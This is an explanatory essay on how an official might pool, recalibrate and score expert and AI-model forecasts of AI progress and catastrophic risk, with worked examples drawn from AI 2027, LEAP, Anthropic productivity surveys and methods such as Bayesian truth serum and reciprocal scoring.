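Suppose eight of ten outside experts honestly say 30%, and the other two say 99% because they want the official to act.

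| Rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Average of log-odds | 56% |
| Mean | 44% |
| Mean, dropping the highest and lowest answer | 39% |
| Mean, dropping the two highest and two lowest | 30% |
| Median | 30% |

Averaging log-odds is a good default when forecasters are honest, but it performs worst here. Trimming works only if it removes at least as many answers from each end as there are dishonest ones there. The official doesn't know that number in advance, and Satopää and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the amount of trimming from a single set of forecasts. In their data, trimming helped the plain mean of untrained forecasters, mostly by undoing its pull towards 50%, and made almost no difference for superforecasters. None of these forecasters had a reason to lie, so the study doesn't show how well trimming works when some do.

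Robust rules also discard honest forecasts from people who know something unusual. If one lab employee has seen an unreleased model pass the milestone and says 95%, a trimmed mean will treat that answer just like an attempt at manipulation. The official should read the reasons behind an extreme answer before a formula removes it.

A reasonable compromise is to take the median within each group and average the log-odds of the three medians. If two out of ten outside experts are dishonest, they have little effect on the result. But if most of the lab staff agreed to exaggerate, their median would be exaggerated too, and no formula that uses only the answers can separate an honest majority from a dishonest one. Weighting the groups equally limits the damage, because the lab staff's median is only one of three.

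### AI models as extra forecasters

AI models answer in minutes and cost little, so the official could add them to the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by mid-2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

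"Indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. It acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, though Good Judgment provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients and so has an interest in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system can score well by repeating the market price without adding anything to it. According to Good Judgment, the forecasting site Metaculus still found its professional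 forecasters well ahead of AI models in its quarterly competitions.

None of this tests forecasts of AI milestones. Jackson and colleagues note that benchmarks such as ForecastBench have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also warn of circularity, since the official would be asking AI systems to judge how capable or dangerous AI systems are.

Combining forecasts from several models, even accurate ones, may add little if their errors are correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research had found among human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

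At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters under the shared-error formula. The true figure may be higher, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. By that measure, two people who say 50% for every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, even though 50% is the right forecast. The human range comes from different questions, so the comparison with the models is rough.

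These were older models without search access, and some had probably seen the answers in training. Removing the questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Newer systems that search in different ways might make more varied errors, or they might all look up the same market prices and make even more similar ones.

Models can also share errors with the human panel. Across five broad topics, Spiro found that the models' biases resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. However, five topics are too few to be confident, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

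The official should therefore count all the AI models as one group. If three models each forecast 50%, counting them as three groups alongside the three human groups would raise the pooled forecast from 35.9% to 43%, while counting them as one would raise it to 39%. Even one group's weight is too much if the models' forecasts were copied from the human panel's forecasts online, so the official should collect the models' forecasts before publishing anyone else's.

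## Correcting for a known bias

Averaging the three groups' forecasts to get 35.9% doesn't remove whatever directional bias they have. If a group has answered enough resolved questions, the official can estimate the bias in its forecasts and subtract it from the next one. This is the simplest kind of recalibration. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) gives the example of an investor who thinks their financial advisers are systematically biased and corrects the advisers' estimates before deciding what to buy.

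### Fitting the correction

The usual formula has two adjustable numbers, a and c:

log-odds(outcome) = a + c × log-odds(forecast)

The left side is the log-odds of the event's true probability. Nobody observes that probability, only whether the event happened, so the official has to fit the formula by logistic regression.

1. Code every question so that "yes" means more AI progress. If half the questions ask whether a record will stay below 80%, a lean towards fast progress raises some forecasts and lowers others, and it cancels out of the fit.
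2. Limit the old forecasts to between 1% and 99%, as for pooling.
3. Try different values of a and c, convert each old forecast into a corrected probability, and keep the pair that makes the actual outcomes most likely.
4. Put the new forecast's log-odds into the formula and convert the result back into a probability.

The number a measures directional bias. If c = 1 and a = −0.8, the group's forecasts have been too high by 0.8 in log-odds, and the correction lowers a forecast of 50% to 31%. The number c measures confidence. Forecasts have been too extreme if c is below 1 and too close to 50% if it is above 1. With a = 0 and c = 0.6, the correction lowers 90% to 79% and raises 10% to 21%. Extremizing is the special case where a is 0 and c is above 1.

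About 1,400 volunteers forecast 176 geopolitical events, each worded as whether something would happen by a deadline. The best fit for their individual forecasts was roughly a = −0.70 and c = 1.16, so when a volunteer said 50%, the event happened about a third of the time. Most of the events didn't happen, and the volunteers had expected too much change. Questions about AI milestones are usually worded the same way, but forecasters in 2022 expected too little change in AI, so the official can't use the volunteers' value of a.

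A short record makes it hard to estimate both a and c well. If a group's 20 old forecasts have a typical spread of 1 in log-odds, the standard error of c is about 0.5, so the official could barely tell serious overconfidence (c = 0.5) from serious underconfidence (c = 1.5). With so few questions, it is better to fix c at 1 and estimate only a.

### Applying only part of it

Suppose lab staff have answered 20 resolved questions, and the fit suggests that they overstate by 0.8 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.5. That standard error is about as small as 20 yes-or-no outcomes allow. Each outcome contributes p(1 − p) of information, which is 0.21 when p is 70%, so 20 contribute 4.2, which gives a standard error of 1/√4.2 ≈ 0.49.

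Taking off the full 0.8 would turn the lab staff's 70% into 51%. But an unbiased group would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time by luck. Shrinkage means applying only part of an estimated correction, and a smaller part when the evidence is weaker. The official starts with a prior, which is a view of how biased such groups tend to be before looking at this group's record. The error record shows misses in both directions, so the official centres the prior on zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 means that only about one group in twenty would be biased by more than 1 in either direction. Then:

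correction = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

= 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4

The prior and the data are equally precise, so the official corrects for half of the estimated bias. This lowers the lab staff's forecast from 70% to 61%, and the average of the three groups' forecasts, taken in log-odds, from 35.9% to 32.9%.

The correction depends heavily on the prior. It would have been 0.64 if the official had thought large biases were common and used a standard deviation of 1, and 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Someone who is sure that lab staff exaggerate might want to centre the prior above zero, but would need better evidence for doing so than the staff's stake in the outcome.

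### Twenty questions that are worth three

The calculation so far assumes that the 20 errors are independent, but a year of unusually fast or slow AI progress can decide many questions at once. If most of the 20 questions were about whether models would pass various test scores by the end of 2026, the official has mostly seen one trend come in above or below expectations and counted it as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

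Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that, across models, scores on the mathematics and computer-use tests in the AI Digest survey largely tracked scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability.

The formula used to discount forecasters with correlated errors also works for questions with correlated errors. For n questions whose errors have correlation r, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, it is 20 / 6.7, or about three. The standard error grows from 0.5 to 1.29, and the correction shrinks to about 0.1.

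| Correlation between errors | Effective number of questions | Standard error | Correction | Lab staff's 70% becomes | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 61% | 32.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 66% | 34.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.29 | 0.10 | 68% | 35.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 69% | 35.4% |

So the record justifies lowering the lab staff's forecast by about two points, rather than the nine it seemed to justify. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

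Spreading the questions out would help. If the 20 came in five unrelated batches of four, with a correlation of 0.3 only inside each batch, they would be worth about 10.5 independent ones. The batches could cover different subjects, such as test scores, revenue and hiring, but then the official would be assuming that lab staff have the same bias on all of them, and the record of past errors suggests otherwise. The batches could instead cover different years, but then the oldest errors may come from people who have since changed their methods. I don't expect that any official will soon have a record that avoids both problems.

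### Stretching a forecast date

Many AI forecasts give a date instead of a probability, and a record of past dates suggests a simple correction. The AI Futures Project spells it out for *AI 2027*: write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are broadly following it and how fast, and then speed up or slow down the remainder to match. As a formula,

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

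The scenario came out in April 2025 (2025.25) and has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, full automation of coding would arrive at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.6, or the summer of 2027.

The result depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. The group's 65% for the 2025 predictions was one of several possible averages, which ranged from 58% to 84%. Here is what the formula gives for the start and end of the scenario's "takeoff", the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which originally took up all of 2027.

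| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

All four rows come from the same 15 graded predictions, so the choice of average is worth about a year.

By August the group had raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Part of that increase came from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, for which the scenario had predicted much faster progress than occurred. The increase therefore can't be attributed entirely to AI progress speeding up.

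Stretching also assumes a constant pace, but the group expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. So it turned off the slowdown in its forecasting model, chose settings that reproduced the stretched dates, and then turned the slowdown back on. At a 65% pace, stretching alone put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Including the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

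An event can also be late because work started late, rather than because progress is slow. Suppose a scenario has one event after 12 months and another after 24, and the first happens after 18. If everything is running at two-thirds speed, the second will happen after 36 months. If the project lost six months at the beginning and then kept to schedule, the second will happen after 30. The official can't determine which correction to use from one late event, but might be able to from two or three events spread over time.

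A wrong starting value causes a similar problem, as the AI Futures Project found with its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Suppose a scenario has AI raising productivity by 20% now and 50% in a year, but the true figures are 5% now and 20% in a year. Judged by levels, progress looks a year behind, because the true gain has only reached the scenario's starting value. But the true gain has quadrupled over that year, while the scenario had it growing by a factor of 2.5.

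### Using growth rates to cancel an exaggeration

That example suggests using growth rates when levels are biased. Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast of the automated coder does this, on the argument that a constant exaggeration by Anthropic's staff cancels out of growth rates. His model tracks the gain from AI, which is uplift minus one, so an uplift of 1.25 is a gain of 0.25 and an uplift of 4 is a gain of 3. The model assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate.

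The average figure in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the reported gain over a baseline of 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. The doubling time is 7 × ln 2 / ln 12, or just under two months. Whether this estimate holds after correction depends on what kind of mistake the staff were making.

| Error in the staff's answers | True uplift, first and second survey | Growth in the gain | Doubling time |
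|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25, 4 | 12 times | 2.0 months |
| Gain overstated threefold both times | 1.08, 2 | 12 times | 2.0 months |
| Uplift overstated by 0.1 both times | 1.15, 3.9 | 19 times | 1.6 months |
| Uplift overstated by 0.2 both times | 1.05, 3.8 | 56 times | 1.2 months |
| Gain overstated threefold, second time only | 1.25, 2 | 4 times | 3.5 months |

A constant multiplicative error in the gain cancels out of the doubling time. A constant additive error does not, because it makes up a larger share of a small gain than of a large one. If staff always add 0.2 to the true uplift, the true gain has been growing faster than they reported. The open-source developers in METR's first trial made a larger error, estimating their uplift at about 1.2 when it was about 0.84. Subtracting that difference of 0.36 from Anthropic's 1.25 leaves 0.89, which is a slowdown, so the gain is negative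 and has no doubling time.

The case in the last row of the table is the most worrying for Kokotajlo's method, and there is some reason to expect it. As AI gets better, people use it for more work that they would not have done by hand, so the time it saves on each task increasingly overstates the value of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives examples from his own workplace, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He also suspects that people spend extra time coding because AI has made it more fun, and that this distortion grows with uplift.

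More basically, the two Anthropic figures don't measure the same thing. As the AI Futures Project notes, the 1.25 was a median from people chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Only six people gave numbers in the earlier survey, and their estimated gains ran from 15% to about 100%. The geometric mean of those six uplifts is 1.35, and using that instead of 1.25 lengthens the doubling time to 2.3 months.

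Anthropic has run two broader surveys of its staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers from across the company, who reported a 50% productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 people across its research teams, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives their median answer as about four times as much output as without AI. A rise in the gain from 50% to 300% over seven months implies a doubling time of 2.7 months. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, but their samples look similar.

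Kokotajlo adjusted the two-month figure upward. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's long-run trend on a capability index. The group therefore dated the model as though it had arrived when the trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He then settled on five months, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the gain was growing more slowly. Lengthening the 2.7 months by the same proportion gives a little under five, so his number looks reasonable, though he reached it differently. But if Mythos Preview was the beginning of faster progress and not a one-off jump, the adjustment removes real growth. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate suggests that it was the beginning of faster progress.

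### The level still matters

A bias that cancels out of the growth rate still affects the forecast through the starting value. Kokotajlo's simple model starts at an uplift of 2 and reaches the automated coder at 20, so the gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at five months each, which moves the date from August 2026 to May 2028. If he had started from the staff's figure of 4, the gain would have needed only 2.7 doublings, and the date would have been September 2027. So he still needed some estimate of how much the staff exaggerate.

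One way to get it is to compare their answers with something that doesn't depend on self-report. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks what this implies for a researcher's total output, if researchers used to spend about half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest standard model of production (Cobb–Douglas), multiplying code output by M multiplies total output by M^β, where β is the share of time that went on coding:

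uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift hardly depends here on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, though in some settings it would. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have shifted hours from coding to other work, so they must have become much faster at coding to produce eight times as much code, whereas if it is a good substitute, they must have shifted hours into coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. Kwa shows that the two effects nearly cancel when output rises about 7.4-fold, so the uplift stays within 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions.

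The quality of the code matters much more. Developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, by the central estimate, though the range was very wide. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but says that others at METR disagree and that no one else has checked the mathematics.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that the multiplier is only 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It objects that outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic asked. A person could truthfully say both that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI and that they would trade AI for being 1.5 times as fast at everything. The second answer is lower because much of last week's work wouldn't have been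 worth doing without AI.

Kwa's figure implies that the staff overstate their reported gain of 3 about twofold, Kokotajlo's implies threefold, and Redwood Research's more than fivefold. Some of this apparent overstatement comes from different definitions rather than exaggeration. An official could reasonably correct the level by a factor of two to five. That range is wide, but it rules out taking the 4 at face value. Starting Kokotajlo's model from 1.55 instead of 2 would move his date from May to about September 2028.

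### Adjusting by judgement

Forecasters also correct their own models for faults they can't measure. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030, because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. He again moved the new model's dates later, but by less, because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

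His success is less clear than it sounds, because neither date has arrived. Lifland was judging his 2030 forecast against his own later opinion, which then changed again. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027. If he is right, the model's forecast of December 2028 was already too late, and his adjustment made the error larger.

Brendan Halstead, his co-author, thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he used 60% and 80% instead. This lowered the log-odds by 0.44 at the first date and 0.81 at the second, which corresponds to a = −0.21 and c = 0.73 in the recalibration formula. Most of his adjustment corrects for overconfidence, and a smaller part corrects for predicting progress that is too fast.

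Judgement can also enter through a model's inputs, where it is harder to see. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements were some of the reasons, but Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, this cut would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change.

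It is still reasonable to adjust a model's forecast by judgement. A model can't include a bottleneck that its authors haven't thought of, and ignoring that limitation would also be a mistake. But the forecaster should publish the unadjusted number next to the adjusted one, as Lifland and Halstead did, so that people can later check which was closer.

### Correct first, or pool first?

If every forecaster gets the same a and c, and the official pools by averaging log-odds, the order makes no difference:

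average of (a + c × Lᵢ) = a + c × (average of Lᵢ)

Subtracting 0.4 from each of the three groups' forecasts and averaging them gives 27.3% in either order. With the plain mean of probabilities, the order matters slightly. Correcting the groups first gives 31.3%, while correcting their mean gives 29.4%.

For the 1,400 volunteers' forecasts, correcting first and then averaging the log-odds worked best. On questions held back from the fit, this improved the Brier score by 26.7% compared with a plain uncorrected mean. Averaging the probabilities and then correcting the result improved it by 21.9%, and correcting first but then averaging probabilities improved it by 19.7%. Giving each volunteer a personal correction, shrunk towards the group's, took more work and raised the improvement only from 26.7% to 28.2%.

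A stronger reason for the official to correct the forecasts before pooling them is that the groups have different biases. A correction of 0.4 for lab staff should lower only their forecast. After pooling, the official can make the same correction only by working out that lab staff have a third of the weight and subtracting 0.133 from the pooled forecast.

Whichever order the official uses, the correction must be fitted to past forecasts of the same kind as those it corrects. Individual forecasts contain noise, which makes people look overconfident because some of their 90% and 10% forecasts are random errors. The median forecast of 40 lab staff contains far less noise, so a value of c fitted to individual forecasts would pull the median too close to 50%.

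It is also easy to correct for the same bias twice. Suppose all three groups lean high by 0.4 in log-odds, and the official subtracts 0.4 from each group's forecast. The pooled forecast correctly falls from 35.9% to 27.3%. If a colleague then finds that earlier, uncorrected pooled forecasts leaned high by 0.4 and subtracts that as well, the forecast falls to 20.1%, which is too low.

### How a correction can make things worse

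A correction based on one kind of question may not apply to another. Suppose the official applies the lab staff's correction of 0.4 to their 10% estimate of a catastrophe, which lowers it to 6.9%. That correction is based on forecasts of test scores and product releases, not catastrophes. Superforecasters have been too low on AI benchmarks, so the same reasoning would raise their catastrophe estimates, even though those errors didn't involve catastrophes either.

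Forecasts of AI benchmarks and AI revenue can need opposite corrections, even when they come from the same person. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who took the AI Digest survey reviewed her answers and found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She had expected the reverse because she thought she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, so a correction based on her memory would have moved both forecasts in the wrong direction.

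Forecasters may also have already corrected for their own bias. Kokotajlo's August forecast takes account of the 75% pace of *AI 2027*. If the official reads about that pace and stretches the forecast again, the slower pace is counted twice. The 21 months to May 2028 become 28, and the date moves to December 2028. The official can't always tell from outcomes alone whether a forecaster has made such a correction. Satopää and colleagues show that a person who knows their own bias and noise and removes them produces forecasts that look exactly like those of an unbiased person with less information. The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters what adjustments they made and what their forecast was beforehand, though an adviser who shades forecasts on purpose may not answer truthfully.

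The hardest failure to prevent is choosing a correction because it gives a welcome answer. The AI Futures team admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing its model's inputs. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift figures. Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him similar dates. That agreement deserves much less weight than if three people working independently had produced it, because he chose the inputs to all three methods while already holding a view about the answer.

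The official has just as much freedom, and could reasonably defend a correction that lowers the pooled figure or one that raises it. To get a low number, the official can treat the lab staff's 20 questions as independent, use a generous prior and take 0.64 off their forecast, which brings the pooled figure down to 31%. The pooled figure rises to 44% if the official instead leaves the lab staff's forecast alone and adds 1 to the superforecasters' log-odds, citing their misses on benchmarks.

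To guard against this, the official can write down the record, the prior, the assumed correlation and the pooling rule before collecting any new forecasts. It also helps to test the correction on questions that weren't used to fit it, which for AI should come from a different year. If the official instead holds back a random few of the 2026 questions, the same trend will have affected the outcomes in both sets, and the correction will seem to work even if it only describes what happened in 2026.

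## Handling risk estimates that cannot be checked

The official may also have to judge how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Correcting experts' forecasts of this risk would require a record of outcomes, which doesn't exist. The official can't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, and nobody could check them if humanity went extinct.

Forecasts of other rare disasters are a weak substitute because each outcome provides little information about bias. Twenty independent outcomes were enough to estimate the bias in forecasts near 70% with a standard error of about 0.5 in log-odds. The same precision would take about 400 outcomes for events with a 1% chance.

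*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares two hypothetical forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that the first is better. Scoring both on the same set of rare events would take far fewer, but no one has even a few hundred comparable AI catastrophes to score.

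### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament asked its superforecasters and domain experts about risks up to 2100, in addition to the short-term questions that have since resolved. These were the median forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
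| Same, caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The any-cause rows cover experts from every field, while the AI rows cover only AI experts. The extinction figures are easy to mix up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, first gives 6% and 1% as the risk from all causes and later, apparently from memory, gives the same figures as the risk from AI alone.

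The medians also don't show how widely forecasts varied within each group. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and could earn money by persuading others. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not be embarrassed by the outcome. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, someone who sincerely expects danger only from much more capable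 systems would make the same forecasts.

Short-run accuracy was uncorrelated with views on long-run risk, so the participants' track records give the official no reason to favour either group. This lack of correlation is weak evidence, though, because few of the resolved questions concerned AI.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* mentions one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, an official who had trusted both groups equally should trust the experts about nine times as much on the arrival of AGI. Otherwise, the official should barely change how much they trust each group, because both groups expected he wouldn't, and neither result would show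 whether AGI is dangerous.

Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how people are asked to state them. According to Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, respondents in an earlier study by the institute gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some everyday risks as examples. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

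### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The LEAP panel returned to the subject between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while the rapid scenario resembles the one described earlier.

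| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

None of these figures is an overall forecast. To get one, the official would have to weight each scenario by its probability. LEAP's best-known figure for this, the 23% quoted earlier as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, is not actually a probability of rapid progress.

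### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. The average expert said 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

An election forecast shows the difference. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

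titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example with 57 panellists. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 49 of the 57 to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. The expected number is then

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21

which is 37% of the panel (titotal's post says 35%). So someone who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress should answer 37%. Working backwards is worse. On the same assumptions, a respondent who answered 23% would have to think rapid progress almost impossible, because 13 out of 57 is already 23%.

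These assumptions are invented, and a respondent who trusted the panel more would give an answer closer to their own probability. The bigger problem is that nobody knows which question people answered. The scenario descriptions were more than three pages long and did not repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. If many others answered the simpler question by mistake, the first report may have been more accurate than the corrected one.

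Bouchard published the criticism in November 2025. By early December the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute maintained that the error had little effect on its main findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a count of the panel's votes will show which respondents predicted them best. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the votes, so that the official can use the first answer and score the second.

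### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Other methods also score people against each other when there is no known outcome. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and estimates what share of the panel will give each answer.

Suppose the official asks a panel of 100 whether today's safety methods would fail on an AI much more capable than people. 60% say yes, but on average members predicted that 75% would. Each person's score has two parts:

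1. **Surprise.** This is the logarithm of the actual share who gave the person's answer, divided by the predicted share. People who said yes get ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and people who said no get ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47. (Prelec's formula uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which makes little difference here.)
2. **Prediction.** For each answer, the organiser multiplies its actual share by ln(person's prediction / actual share), and adds up the results. Someone who predicted 60% gets 0, the best possible score. Someone who predicted 75% gets 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.05.

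The first part rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect more noes than someone who believes it is yes. That person will think the panel underestimates how common "no" is, and so should expect an honest "no" to earn a positive score. The same goes for people who believe yes. The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same background beliefs and expect one another to be honest.

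*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest, though honest answers can still be wrong.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions in 2017 to look for the right answer. Their rule is to choose whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Here that is "no", because 40% chose it and members expected only 25% to.

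Siding with the minority can be mathematically justified. Suppose alarming evidence is common, so that 85% of the panel would see some if the methods were going to fail and 60% would see some even if they weren't. The members know these rates, and before seeing any evidence they all put the chance of failure at 65%.

| | Chance of failure, given own evidence | Answer | Predicted share of yes votes |
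|---|---|---|---|
| Members who saw alarming evidence | 72% | Yes | 78% |
| Members who didn't | 41% | No | 70% |

If the methods would work, 60% of members vote yes and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 70% = 75%, as in the official's panel. If the methods would fail, 85% vote yes, which is more than anyone predicted. So a share of yes votes below the average prediction points to "no", even though most members sincerely and reasonably voted yes.

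Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions with known answers, including US state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices and skin lesion diagnoses. It made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On those questions, some people knew the answer and knew that others would get it wrong. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it is Harrisburg can predict the mistake. It isn't obvious that anyone has comparable knowledge about AI in 2100.

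### Pivoting on predicted averages

Palley and Soll (2019) developed a related method for numerical estimates. It addresses the problem that when everyone has read the same report, averaging their answers gives that report too much weight.

Suppose a report puts the annual damage from AI-enabled fraud at $20 billion. Each member of a large panel has read it and also has a private estimate based on other evidence. These private estimates vary but average $10 billion. If each one is as reliable as the report, members weight the two equally, and their answers average $15 billion. The best estimate is close to $10 billion, though, because the errors in the many private estimates cancel out when averaged, but the report's error is repeated in every answer.

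The organiser also asks members to predict the panel's average answer. They know that everyone gave half the weight to the report's $20 billion, and their best guess about other people's private evidence is their own answer, which averages $15 billion. So the average prediction is $17.5 billion. The simplest version of the method moves away from that prediction by the size of the gap:

pivoted estimate = average answer + (average answer − average prediction)

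= 15 + (15 − 17.5) = $12.5 billion

This removes half of the error. If the official knew that members gave their private evidence half the weight, they could divide the gap of −2.5 by 0.5 to remove all of the error and reach an estimate of $10 billion. In Palley and Soll's studies, pivoting could significantly outperform the plain average.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is the method researchers have tested most directly on forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

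Forecasters could satisfy this rule without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one forecaster always does the careful modelling, and the other two know this and expect careful modelling to lead to the same number, their best option is to do it too.

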